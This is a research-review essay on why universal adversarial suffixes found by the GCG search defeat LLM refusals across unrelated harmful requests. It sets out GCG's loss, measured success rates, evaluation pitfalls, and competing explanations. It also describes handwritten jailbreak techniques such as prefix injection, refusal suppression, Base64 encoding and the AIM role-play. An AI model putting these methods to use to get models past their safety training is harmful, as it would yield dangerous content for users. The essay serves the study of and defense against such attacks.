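# Universal adversarial suffixes: why one string can defeat refusals of many unrelated harmful requests

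## What is a universal adversarial suffix, and what about it needs explaining?

A universal adversarial suffix is a short string of text that makes a safety-trained language model answer many unrelated harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The user adds the string to the end of the request. An automated search produces the string, which usually reads as gibberish. Most of the suffixes that researchers have studied come from the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) search method, which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Zou and colleagues write on the project's website that automation allows "a virtually unlimited number" of such attacks.

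Universal suffixes are puzzling because they work on unrelated requests. The same short string of nonsense can undo a model's refusal to give bomb-making instructions and its refusal to write a defamatory article about a politician. These requests have little in common, so a model might be expected to refuse them for different reasons. To see why this is surprising, and which parts are most surprising, we need to know where refusals come from and what a model does with its input.

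### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing from the web, some of it objectionable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen material, until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning as having two aims, which are that the model should give helpful answers to innocuous requests and refuse harmful ones.

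The prevailing training method in 2023, as Zou and colleagues outline it, started with human annotators stating which answers they preferred. Developers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Some developers also gave the reward model written rules, or explanations of what is objectionable about a harmful instruction. The training works as intended when nobody attacks the model. The 13 open chat models that Arditi and colleagues examined refused nearly all the harmful requests put to them plainly, and typically answered the harmless ones.

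All of this training changes the model's weights, which also hold everything else it has learnt, rather than giving it a list of forbidden topics to check. Some companies also put a separate filter in front of a model (Zou and colleagues suspected one on the Claude chat site in 2023), but getting past that filter is a different problem. An adversarial suffix defeats the refusal that training has put into the weights. The model keeps its ability to write the harmful answer after this training, which is why Zou and colleagues call alignment training a "posthoc 'repair'" of models that can already produce harmful content.

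### What the model receives

The user's message is only part of the text a chat model receives. The system text comes first and contains the developer's general instructions, such as to be helpful and avoid harm. A marker then opens the user's turn, followed by the request and, in an attack, the adversarial suffix directly after it. Next come the chat-template tokens, a few fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. Their number varies between models (Akar, 2026, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*). The answer begins right after them. An ordinary user controls only the message, and a universal attack leaves the request in that message unchanged and alters only the suffix.

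A model handles all this as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the sequence so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

Between input and output lies a stack of layers, 26 of them in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google on which much of the research on suffixes relies. At every layer the model holds a vector of numbers for every token. This vector is the token's activation, and each layer adds to it twice. If x_i is the activation of token number i at the start of a layer, then, leaving some technical details aside,

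x̃_i = x_i + Attention(x_1, …, x_i)

x_i (next layer) = x̃_i + MLP(x̃_i)

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Attention is the only component that moves information between tokens, as Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) stress in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. To update a token's activation, attention computes a score between 0 and 1 for each earlier token, multiplies a transformed copy of that earlier token's activation by the score, and adds the result to the later token's activation. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own scores.

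Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Because a suffix comes after the request, it cannot change any activation at the request's tokens, so it can affect a refusal only through activations at later tokens. The model computes the first token of its answer from the activation at the last chat-template token, which the request and the suffix influence only through attention.

### What the search looks for

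GCG needs access to a model's weights. It starts from an arbitrary string of fixed length (20 tokens in Zou and colleagues' experiments) and swaps tokens to lower a number called the loss. There are far too many possible swaps to try them all, so GCG uses the gradient to estimate how each one would change the loss. It then picks out promising swaps, computes the exact loss for some of them, keeps the best, and repeats.

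Everything about the resulting string depends on what the loss rewards. Write r for the request, s for the suffix and t_r for an affirmative opening, the first few words of a compliant answer to r. The loss is

L(r, s) = −log p(t_r | r, s)

where p is the probability that the model begins its answer with exactly t_r, that is, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the ones before it. A model certain to produce the opening has a loss of zero. If the probability is one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9. Nothing after the opening enters the calculation. Zou and colleagues bet that a model which has started to comply will carry on.

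Zou and colleagues search for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing and repeating the request. For a question about building a bomb, the target opening is "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". Targeting a complete harmful answer would prescribe one wording where many would do, and would tie the suffix to a single request. Targeting only the word "Sure" would favor some suffixes that merely change the subject. For example, a string that meant "never mind, tell me a joke" would make "Sure" very likely, but the model would then tell a joke. With the longer target, that string would score badly because the words after "Sure" would be unlikely.

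For a universal suffix the search adds up the losses for several requests, r_1 to r_m, and looks for the one string that makes the total small:

minimise over s: L(r_1, s) + L(r_2, s) + … + L(r_m, s)

Zou and colleagues used 25 requests, adding each new one only after the current string worked on the earlier ones. This gave better results than starting with all 25. The suffix is the same for every request, but each request has its own target opening for the reply, so the words that differ between openings have to come from the request. A string with a low total loss must somehow stop the model from refusing while leaving it able to respond to whatever was asked.

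### Universality and transfer

The literature uses "transfer" for two different things. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, separate them as "intra-model" and "inter-model" transfer. The intra-model kind is success on other requests put to the same model, and the plainer name for it is universality. Its measure is a simple share:

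universality of s = requests on which s succeeds ÷ requests on which researchers try s

Transfer in the narrower sense means that a suffix works on a model that wasn't used in the search. Zou and colleagues also sought this by adding up losses over several small open models. Their strings often worked on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, but almost never on Claude 2. Akar likewise tests suffixes separately on new requests and on new models.

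Universality across requests and transfer between models can have quite different causes. Zou and colleagues suggest that their strings did well on GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna, an open model on which they ran the search, had learnt from ChatGPT's answers. That plausibly explains why two models share a weakness, but not why, within Vicuna alone, a string that works for a request about explosives also works for one about fraud. Universality would still need explaining even if no suffix had ever worked on a second model.

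### Three facts to explain

*One string works on unrelated requests.* Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a test set with 500 harmful instructions on themes that include threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal advice. On both open models they tested, a suffix found using 25 of these instructions also worked on most of 100 others that the search had not used.

The search partly explains why the suffix works on many requests. It scored each string by its total over 25 requests, so it would have replaced one that worked only on requests about explosives. This favours general strings, but it does not explain why a general string existed. A model's refusals might have differed so much that no 20-token string could defeat them all, and the same search would then have found little.

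*The string is mostly unreadable.* Ben-Tov and colleagues call GCG suffixes "unintelligible and opaque", in contrast with jailbreaks that people write by hand, such as a story about a grandmother who explained bombs at bedtime. Some suffixes are partly readable. Zou and colleagues found one with a fragment that reads like an instruction to repeat the first sentence beginning with "Sure", which is close to what the loss is designed to produce. Another had stray words about grammar and colons but no evident sense. They also report an anecdotal impression that searching over more requests and models tends to give strings with more discernible structure.

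It is not very surprising that the search turns up gibberish, since the loss doesn't reward making sense. It is harder to explain why the gibberish has a consistent effect across requests. A readable instruction such as "begin your answer with 'Sure'" can work generally because it applies to any request, and developers have trained the model to follow instructions whatever the topic. There is no such ready explanation for a jumble of fragments. Selection over many requests explains which strings survive, but not how a surviving string acts on the model. Perhaps the jumble functions as an instruction that the model can read and people can't, but that would need to be shown.

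A suffix found using a single request often works on others. The workshop paper *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* presents as unintuitive its finding that a GCG suffix is "inherently universal and transferable" even when the search used one model and one request. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) later published a fuller version as *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*.

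Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this at scale by producing 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each from one request, and trying them on a set of 741 requests. Most succeeded on more than 2% of the set, and the strongest on 20 to 60%. Success on 2% is weak evidence by itself, since that is about 15 requests and the model may have been close to answering some of them anyway. Such borderline cases are a much less likely explanation for success on 20 to 60%. A good explanation of universality has to account for both the many single-request suffixes that barely generalise and the few that generalise widely.

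Selection for generality cannot explain this case, because the loss contained only one request and one opening, which spelled out the particular thing requested. The search would have succeeded with a string that exploited some quirk in the wording of that request. Ball and colleagues generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four models and charted which suffixes worked on which requests, leaving out requests that a model answered without a suffix. Some suffixes failed on the request they were generated for but worked on others. The search cannot have fitted those suffixes to requests it never used, so the explanation must lie largely in something the requests have in common inside the model.

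## How universal are these suffixes when measured?

A suffix meant to work on every request might be weaker on any given one than a suffix made for that request alone. Zou and colleagues measured both kinds in 2023. The shared suffix came from their search over 25 AdvBench requests, and they tested it on 100 others. For the tailored suffixes, they ran a separate search for each of the first 100 requests in AdvBench and tested each suffix only on its own request. Every search ran for 500 steps.

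For comparison they also used an older search method, AutoPrompt. At each step AutoPrompt settles on one position in the string and considers swaps only there, whereas GCG considers swaps at every position. These are the success rates on the two open models:

| Model | Search | Tailored suffixes, each on its own request | Shared suffix, on the 25 requests in the search | Shared suffix, on 100 other requests |
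|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 45% | 36% | 35% |

On Vicuna, almost every attack succeeds, so shared and tailored suffixes can differ only slightly. On Llama-2, the shared GCG suffix worked on 84% of the requests not used in the search, while suffixes tailored to individual requests worked on only 56% of them. The shared suffix did almost as well on new requests as on the original 25, so the search had barely overfitted it to those 25.

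Each figure for a shared suffix is the score of one string. For a score of 84% on 100 requests, the choice of test requests gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. That margin doesn't include variation between runs of the search, and another run might have produced a better or worse string.

### What the gap on Llama-2 shows

If a shared suffix works on a request, a separate search for that request could have found it too. Tailored suffixes failed on 44 requests in 100 and the shared suffix on 16. If the two sets of 100 requests are about equally hard, then for at least 28 requests in 100 there was a working suffix that the separate search missed. The tailored suffixes' 56% success rate therefore measures how well GCG searches under these settings, not how many requests have a working suffix.

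Several features of the search could have produced the gap. The joint search used far more computation to find its one string, since Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that a search over n requests takes as much computation as n separate searches. It also had a better starting point for most of its requests. Requests joined the search one by one, so the string already worked on others when the twentieth was added, whereas each separate search started from scratch. Starting points do seem to matter. Ben-Tov and colleagues kept the loss the same but began some single-request searches from a handwritten jailbreak instead of the usual row of exclamation marks, and the resulting suffixes mostly worked on more requests.

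The loss also predicts success imperfectly. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps and measured how often each one worked. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the most successful one, either over the whole run or among the last 50. They attribute this to what they call token shift. In a made-up example, an affirmative opening has ten tokens. One suffix gives the first token, "Sure", a probability of only 0.1, but makes the other nine practically certain once "Sure" has appeared. Its loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Another suffix gives each of the ten tokens a probability of 0.75, for a loss of about 2.9. GCG would keep the first suffix, even though the model would then usually not start with "Sure".

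This may be less of a problem in a joint search. The openings all start with "Sure" and then differ by request, so a string that raises the probability of "Sure" helps with all 25 requests at once. This is a conjecture, but it would help explain why more requests made the search more successful.

AutoPrompt's results are a good reason not to attribute the gap to Llama-2 itself. With AutoPrompt, tailored suffixes do better, succeeding 45% of the time compared with 35% for the shared suffix on new requests. Tailored suffixes also do better on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests with its own automatic judge. For Llama-2-7B, Arditi and colleagues list success rates there of 34.5% for GCG suffixes tailored to each request and 20% for a general one. So shared suffixes aren't reliably better than tailored ones. The better-supported finding is that a single string can work on many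 different requests, and the 84% is an example of how often it can work when the search does well.

### The best suffix and the typical one

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports the highest figure for a suffix generated from a single request. Huang and colleagues generated 50 suffixes on Llama-2, and the best worked on 92% of the harmful requests. They infer that some suffixes directly switch off the model's "safety feature" instead of forcing it to repeat one target phrase. Simple repetition is unlikely to explain the 92%, since the target phrase named only one of the requests, but the figure doesn't show what the suffix does instead.

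Typical suffixes do much worse. Ben-Tov and colleagues picked ten requests at random, ran a separate GCG search on each, and repeated this with three random seeds on each of three models. The resulting suffixes had an average universality of 11% on Gemma 2 2B, 2% on Llama 3.1 8B and 35% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Arditi and colleagues, working with Qwen 1.8B, found one broadly effective suffix among 100.

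These results are compatible, because the best of a batch and the average of a batch are different quantities. Suppose one suffix in 25 is strong and the rest are nearly useless. The chance that a batch of 50 contains at least one strong suffix is

1 − (24/25)^50 ≈ 0.87

Reported results therefore depend on whether a researcher picks the best of 50 suffixes, which is usually strong, or averages them, which gives a low number. Huang and colleagues' phrase "inherently universal" fits the best suffix much better than the typical one.

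Some suffixes are much better than others, and the gap is too large to be luck. Suppose all 50 suffixes were equally good, each with an 11% chance of success on every request, and researchers tested them on 100 requests. Their scores would typically vary by about 3 points around 11%, and the best would score about 18%. Picking the best suffix on the same requests used to score it does inflate its score, but far too little to explain 92%.

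The selection matters more for conclusions about typical suffixes. Arditi and colleagues studied the internal effects of their one good suffix, so their results describe an exceptional string. Ben-Tov and colleagues collected 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 from 300 GCG searches, and included strings from intermediate steps because they wanted suffixes of widely differing universality. Their collection is therefore not a random sample of GCG's output either. It is well suited to studying what separates strong suffixes from weak ones, but averages over complete searches are better for estimating how common strong ones are.

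Including more requests in the search does not guarantee a universal suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues also compared ten single-request searches with one joint search over the same ten requests, using the same total budget. At least one single-request suffix beat the joint suffix in all three repetitions on Qwen 2.5 and in two of the three on Llama 3.1, but none did on Gemma 2. On Llama 3.1, more than a third of the single-request suffixes beat the joint one even though their average universality was only 2%, so the joint search must also have produced a weak suffix in some repetitions.

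A low average can also mean that the search failed altogether. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports GCG success rates on HarmBench ranging from 1.9% on Llama 3 8B to 82.4% on Qwen 14B. If GCG hardly ever breaks a model, its suffixes can't be universal on that model, but a universal string may still exist. Huang and colleagues raised a similar 2% success rate on Llama-3 to over 56% by adding a loss term that targets the safety feature itself. Working suffixes therefore existed, but the search with the original loss had mostly missed them.

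### What an average can hide

Suppose researchers try four suffixes on each of four requests, and a quarter of the sixteen pairs succeed. The table shows three invented sets of results with that average, where 1 means success and 0 means refusal.

| Case | Suffix | Explosives | Fraud | Malware | Defamation | Universality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong suffix | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
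| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| One weak request | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Particular pairings | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| | C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

If the successes come from one strong suffix, something about string A needs explaining. If they come from one weak request, the suffixes are not special, and the model was perhaps close to answering the defamation request anyway. If they come from particular pairings, each string works on only one request, and there is no universality to explain.

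A simple formula separates the three. For suffix s and request r, write the result as

y(s, r) = m + a(s) + b(r) + c(s, r)

Here m is the overall average, 0.25 in every case. The term a(s) is how far the suffix's average lies above or below m, b(r) is the same for the request, and c(s, r) is whatever remains for that particular pair. With one strong suffix, a is +0.75 for A and −0.25 for the others, and b and c are zero. With one weak request, only b differs from zero. With particular pairings, every suffix and every request has the same average, so a and b are zero and only c differs from zero.

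Actual results will be a mixture, but the spread among suffixes already rules out some possibilities. If there were only weak requests, or only particular pairings of this tidy kind, every suffix would have the same universality. On Gemma 2, universality ranges from almost zero to 60% on the same 741 requests, so a(s) must be large. Pairings alone also fit badly with the suffixes Ball and colleagues describe that failed on their own request but worked on others. But even the strongest single-request suffixes on Gemma 2 failed on at least 40% of the requests. We can't tell from their row averages whether they all fail on the same requests or each fails on different ones.

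Universality is easy to confuse with the "ensemble" success rate that Zou and colleagues report, which is the share of requests on which at least one of several suffixes works. In the invented table, this rate is 100% both with one strong suffix and with suffixes that each work only on particular requests. In Zou and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5, the best single short suffix worked on 47% of 388 requests. Three suffixes joined into one long string worked on 80%, and at least one of the available strings worked on 87%.

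### What counts as a success

Every entry in such a table depends on how the researchers judged success. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, which sometimes took human judgement. Ben-Tov and colleagues graded each answer from 0 to 1 with a classifier from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. They counted grades of at least 0.65 as successes, grades up to 0.35 as failures, and anything between as borderline. Only successes count towards a suffix's universality. A suffix with 150 successes and 100 borderline answers on the 741 requests would have a universality of 20%, or 34% if borderline answers also counted.

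Many early experiments used a cruder judge that searches the beginning of an answer for stock phrases of refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot", and counts a success if it finds none. Zhou and colleagues show that this method can both count failed attacks as successes and miss successful ones. If the program checks only the first 32 tokens, it can miss a refusal that comes later. If it checks 512, it may count an answer as a refusal because of a warning that follows the harmful content. It also counts a success when an answer promises a guide to cyberbullying but only repeats the promise, or when an answer agrees and then changes the subject. It can also count a harmful answer as a refusal because the request contained a word on the list, such as "illegally".

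These errors especially distort measurements of universality because they don't cancel out over many requests. Suppose a suffix makes the model repeat its affirmative opening endlessly for every request. A phrase search would measure its universality as 100%, even though a judge who read the answers would score it zero. GCG could easily produce such a string because its loss rewards that opening. High universality is therefore more convincing when the judge has looked at the content of the answers, as in the experiments of Zou and colleagues and Ben-Tov and colleagues.

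Even judges that read content can disagree. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports attack success rates from two AI judges and describes one as more lenient. Its attacks edit the model instead of adding a suffix, but judges can disagree about suffix attacks too. Comparing 92% in one paper with 11% in another therefore partly measures differences between the judges.

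The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts per request. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the model's most probable token at every step, so each pair of suffix and request yields one fixed answer. Zou and colleagues sampled eight answers per request from Google's PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of them was harmful. An attack that works one time in ten has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries.

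### Which requests, and which models

Zou and colleagues took both the 25 requests used to find the suffix and the 100 used to test it from the same benchmark, AdvBench. A suffix that works on both sets has generalised to new requests similar to those in AdvBench, but not necessarily to other kinds of harmful request. Similarity between requests also reduces the effective sample size. If 100 requests consisted of 20 groups of near-duplicates that always succeed or fail together, the margin of error around a score of 84% would be about 16 percentage points instead of 7.

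Small differences in a request's wording can decide whether an attack works. One member of Zou's team spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request on which the attack on GPT-3.5 had failed, for example changing "Generate instructions" to "Create a tutorial". The attack then worked on nearly all of them. If a benchmark's requests are phrased similarly, a suffix's score may therefore be too high or too low, depending on how well the suffix suits that phrasing.

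Ben-Tov and colleagues partly guard against this by adding 221 requests from StrongREJECT, which they describe as harder because the requests are for specific harmful acts rather than general instructions. The other 520 of their 741 requests come from AdvBench, as do all the requests they used in the searches, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects results on the kind of request used to find the suffixes.

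*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) provides the broadest test of new requests. It calls adversarial suffixes "triggers" and tests those from the model combinations that had worked best for Zou and colleagues. Llama-Guard, an automatic judge, scores the answers, and the paper measures how much the triggers raise the attack success rate, averaged over three triggers for each combination. Counting only the increase leaves out requests that the model would have answered anyway. The triggers did not carry over to models whose developers had used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Models whose developers had relied on fine-tuning with example answers were much easier to break.

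The title *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* refers to failed transfer between models. Within a single model, the paper's results support Zou and colleagues on universality. On the fine-tuned models, triggers that worked on the requests used in the search also worked "surprisingly well" on requests from five safety benchmarks, including requests from other domains. This is evidence that universality isn't just an artefact of AdvBench, at least for models of that kind. For models trained with human feedback, the failed transfer doesn't settle whether a trigger can be universal, because a trigger that doesn't work on a model at all is not evidence about whether a better one would work on many requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained with human feedback, and the suffixes that reached 84% and 92% on it came from searches on Llama-2 itself.

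## Does a conflict between training objectives predict one string for every request?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a well-known explanation of jailbreaks, traces them to two faults in safety training: competing objectives and mismatched generalization. It came out in July 2023, the same month as GCG, and addresses attacks that people write by hand. Zou and colleagues cite it in the GCG paper, so its hypotheses were not fitted to GCG suffixes, and universality is a fair test of them.

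### Two faults in safety training

Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and the same answer cannot always serve all three aims. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based. In simplified form, its reinforcement learning maximised

reward − β × (drift from the base model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

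where β and γ are fixed weights. A refusal may earn a high reward and still cost too much on the other two terms. An attacker exploits competing objectives with a prompt that leaves the model only two options: the harmful answer, or a response that its training in language and instruction-following has made very unlikely.

One such attack, prefix injection, tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, agreeable opening. According to Wei and colleagues, the model obeys because the instruction looks harmless and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. The model then continues with the harmful answer because ordinary text hardly ever turns into a refusal after an opening like that. Another attack, refusal suppression, forbids apologies and words such as "cannot" and "unfortunately", which makes the usual beginnings of a refusal less likely.

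Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining includes far more varied text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs that its developers never taught it to refuse. The main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learnt to read Base64, and its safety training probably contained no requests written that way. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read it, and requests encoded in it mostly produced answers that were neither refusals nor harmful. The hypothesis implies this result, since a model can't carry out a request it doesn't understand.

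### The experiments on GPT-4 and Claude

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tried 30 attacks on 32 harmful requests, which ranged from stealing a car to making nerve gas. Half the requests came from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's data on attempts to provoke its models. The researchers labelled every answer by hand. They then tried the three best attacks on 317 more requests, which GPT-4 had written and which neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer without an attack. They did not look at these requests until they had collected the answers, to avoid tailoring the attacks to them.

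Most attacks apply the same recipe to every request, so their success rates measure universality. The scores are out of date because developers replaced both models long ago.

| Attack | GPT-4, 32 requests | Claude v1.3, 32 requests | GPT-4, 317 requests | Claude v1.3, 317 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | | |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | | |
| Prefix injection with "Hello!" as the opening | 6% | 0% | | |
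| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | | |
| Refusal suppression with the rules inverted | 0% | 0% | | |
| Base64 for both request and answer | 34% | 38% | | |
| AIM, a role-play text from a jailbreak-sharing site | 75% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Five techniques combined | 94% | 81% | 93% | 87% |

The version with "Hello!" is a control. It is just as easy for the model to obey, but a refusal can naturally follow a greeting. With this change, the number of requests that GPT-4 answered harmfully fell from seven to two, compared with one when there was no attack. This suggests that the wording of the opening matters, and that telling the model how to begin is not enough. A difference of five requests is thin evidence, but the drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo was larger, from nine to one. Claude v1.3 can't be used for this comparison because prefix injection never worked on it. The control for refusal suppression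 is more convincing. It replaced the rules with their opposites, such as a suggestion to consider apologising, and none of the three models gave any harmful answers.

The combined attack did about as well on the 317 new requests as on the original 32. It also rewrites each request in Base64, so it isn't a fixed string. AIM is closer to a universal suffix because it places the request inside a fixed text, and it worked on most requests put to GPT-4. So handwritten attacks could be highly universal before GCG existed.

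### Does the conflict belong to the request or to the attack?

There are two ways to understand a conflict between objectives, and they lead to different expectations about universality. To compare them, let M(r) be the margin by which a model's training favours refusing request r over answering it. Let K(s, r) be the push towards answering that string s adds. The model complies when

K(s, r) > M(r)

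On a request-specific reading, each refusal depends on its own balance of helpfulness against harm. Answering a question about explosives requires explaining chemistry, whereas a defamatory article requires persuasive writing, so a string that overcomes one refusal may have no effect on the other. K then depends heavily on the request. A string might also shift the balance slightly toward compliance for every request, but that would overcome refusals only for mild requests, where the margin is small.

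On a general reading, the attack creates the conflict by adding a requirement, such as a prescribed opening, that is the same for every topic. K then hardly varies between requests, and a string works on all of them if its push exceeds the largest margin.

Wei and colleagues allow for the general reading, writing that jailbreaks "can be constructed in an input-agnostic way", unlike many earlier adversarial examples. Their best attacks are recipes that can be applied to any request. Later papers sometimes describe the conflict more narrowly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that puts helpfulness before harmlessness "in response to a given prompt", which could suggest a separate balance for each request. But its example is a harmful request disguised as an educational question, and that disguise fits many topics. *Generalization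 Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) likewise mentions phrases such as "for research". In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), the conflict is between refusing abruptly and continuing an unfinished text coherently, so it depends more on the prompt's form than on its subject.

None of these papers defends the strict request-specific reading, but it is worth testing because it is a natural view for anyone who assumes that a model refuses different requests for different reasons.

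### What each reading predicts

The shared suffix on Llama-2 worked on 84% of new requests, which is hard to reconcile with a push that depends heavily on the topic. If the request-specific reading is defended by saying that the string pushes very hard on every request, then the common push explains universality, and the separate balances explain only the remaining failures. The general reading also allows for some failures. Zou and colleagues found that models could still hesitate over requests involving extreme harm, as expected if a common push met unequal margins.

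Neither reading predicts that unreadable strings will work, since a jumble usually contains no clear demand for the model to obey. Zou and colleagues also tried a plain English instruction to start with "Sure, here's". GPT-3.5 then complied with 5.7% of 388 requests, up from 1.8% with no attack, whereas the best single short suffix reached 47.4%. Both attacks are meant to produce much the same opening, so if the conflict depended on the model reading a demand, the clear version should do at least as well as the garbled one. GPT-3.5's developers may have trained it against the plain version, but that would not explain why the training failed to extend to the suffix.

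Under the request-specific reading, a suffix found using a single request should work best on that request and on others like it. Ball and colleagues saw some suffixes fail on their own request but work on others. This is unexpected if the search fits the push to one request's balance, but easy to explain if the push is common to all requests. For example, a suffix with a push of 3 fails on its own request if the margin there is 5, but succeeds on requests with margins of 1 and 2.

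The general reading therefore does better, but it doesn't explain why some suffixes are more universal than others. The suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues collected all came from searches for an affirmative opening, yet their universality ranged from almost zero to 60%. If aiming at such an opening were enough to create the conflict, their universality should have varied much less.

### Are the strings merely unfamiliar?

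Mismatched generalization offers a simple explanation for why unreadable strings work. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) classify optimised suffixes as a case of mismatched generalization rather than competing objectives. They argue that developers collect undesirable answers in natural language for safety training and pay little attention to gibberish in the input. This would explain why a suffix can work better than a plain instruction. It might also explain universality, since an odd string is equally odd after a request about explosives or one about fraud.

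However, random strings are odd too. Arditi and colleagues gave 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B in three versions: alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a freshly drawn random suffix of the same length. They measured activity along the refusal direction, an internal signal whose removal makes the model refuse less. The signal was strong for the plain requests and stayed strong with random suffixes, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The experiment covers only one model and one suffix chosen because it worked, but it shows that adding a string of that length is not enough to weaken the signal.

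But random changes to a prompt can defeat some refusals. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models on 450 requests, with 25 random alterations of each. Some alterations changed, inserted or deleted characters within the request. Others added a string of random characters, either at the end, as GCG does, or elsewhere. Character changes raised attack success rates by at least 10 percentage points on nearly all the models. Added strings were consistently less effective, in some cases by half or more. Vega and colleagues suggest that character changes split the request into unusual tokens while preserving its meaning, which takes it outside the data used for safety training.

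Unfamiliarity may therefore have some effect, but these gains are very different from universality, since an attacker with 25 tries needs only a small chance of success on each. Vega and colleagues also used a single fixed answer to the unaltered request in their main comparison. When they let the models sample varied answers instead, random alterations generally lowered the success rate, although deleting characters still helped on a few models. Much of the original gain may thus have come from having more attempts.

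The inserted strings were also only 5% as long as the request, or 10 characters for a 200-character request. They are therefore a weaker test of unfamiliarity than Arditi and colleagues' random suffixes, which were as long as the adversarial suffix.

Even gibberish modelled on successful suffixes usually fails. Kumar and colleagues trained a language model on strings that had already worked so that it could write new suffixes in the style of GCG. When they sampled 100 strings for each request, an average of about seven distinct ones made Llama-2 comply, according to two automatic judges. In an earlier test, a generator that began as a pretrained language model found a working string within 100 tries for 96% of requests, compared with 74% for one trained from scratch. This suggests that working suffixes have some structure, because knowledge of ordinary language would be unlikely to help if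 they were pure noise.

*Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) proposes a different source of that structure. It derives suffixes from harmless datasets, such as a collection of poems, and reports that some harmless features can also work as adversarial features. On this view, a suffix may contain features the model can use, even if it looks meaningless to people.

Wei and colleagues' own Base64 results also suggest that unfamiliar input is not enough on its own to defeat refusals. When they encoded only the request and let GPT-4 answer in plain text, it refused 88% of the time and gave harmful answers to 9% of requests. Asking for an encoded answer as well raised the second figure to 34%. GPT-4 therefore refused most requests in the first test, even though its safety training had probably never included Base64 input. A GCG attack is less unusual in one respect, since the request itself remains in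 plain English.

A more careful version of the reply is that safety training covers most gibberish but leaves gaps, and that GCG finds them. Safety training can generalise unevenly. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* reports that tuning a model to refuse three kinds of unfinished prompt left it more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. Gaps would also explain why random strings usually fail while selected ones succeed.

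This version is plausible, but it doesn't explain universality. We can no longer use the label "out of distribution" to locate the gaps, because it applies equally to the strings that fail. The label also doesn't explain why a string that opens a gap for explosives should open one for defamation. The gaps would have to coincide across requests, which is much easier to explain if the refusals depend on something they share.

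### Prediction or redescription?

The two hypotheses helped predict which handwritten attacks would work. Wei and colleagues based attacks on them that succeeded on requests not used in the design, and most of the controls came out as expected. For example, the Base64 attack failed on a model that couldn't read Base64.

The two hypotheses mostly classify suffixes after they have succeeded. A GCG suffix could be classed under competing objectives because the search optimizes for an agreeable opening to the model's response, or under mismatched generalization because the string is gibberish. If every successful string fits at least one of these categories, its success is not evidence for either hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* calls the pair a "prominent hypothesis" but describes the causes of jailbreaks as insufficiently understood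 and adds a third factor, robustness deficiencies.

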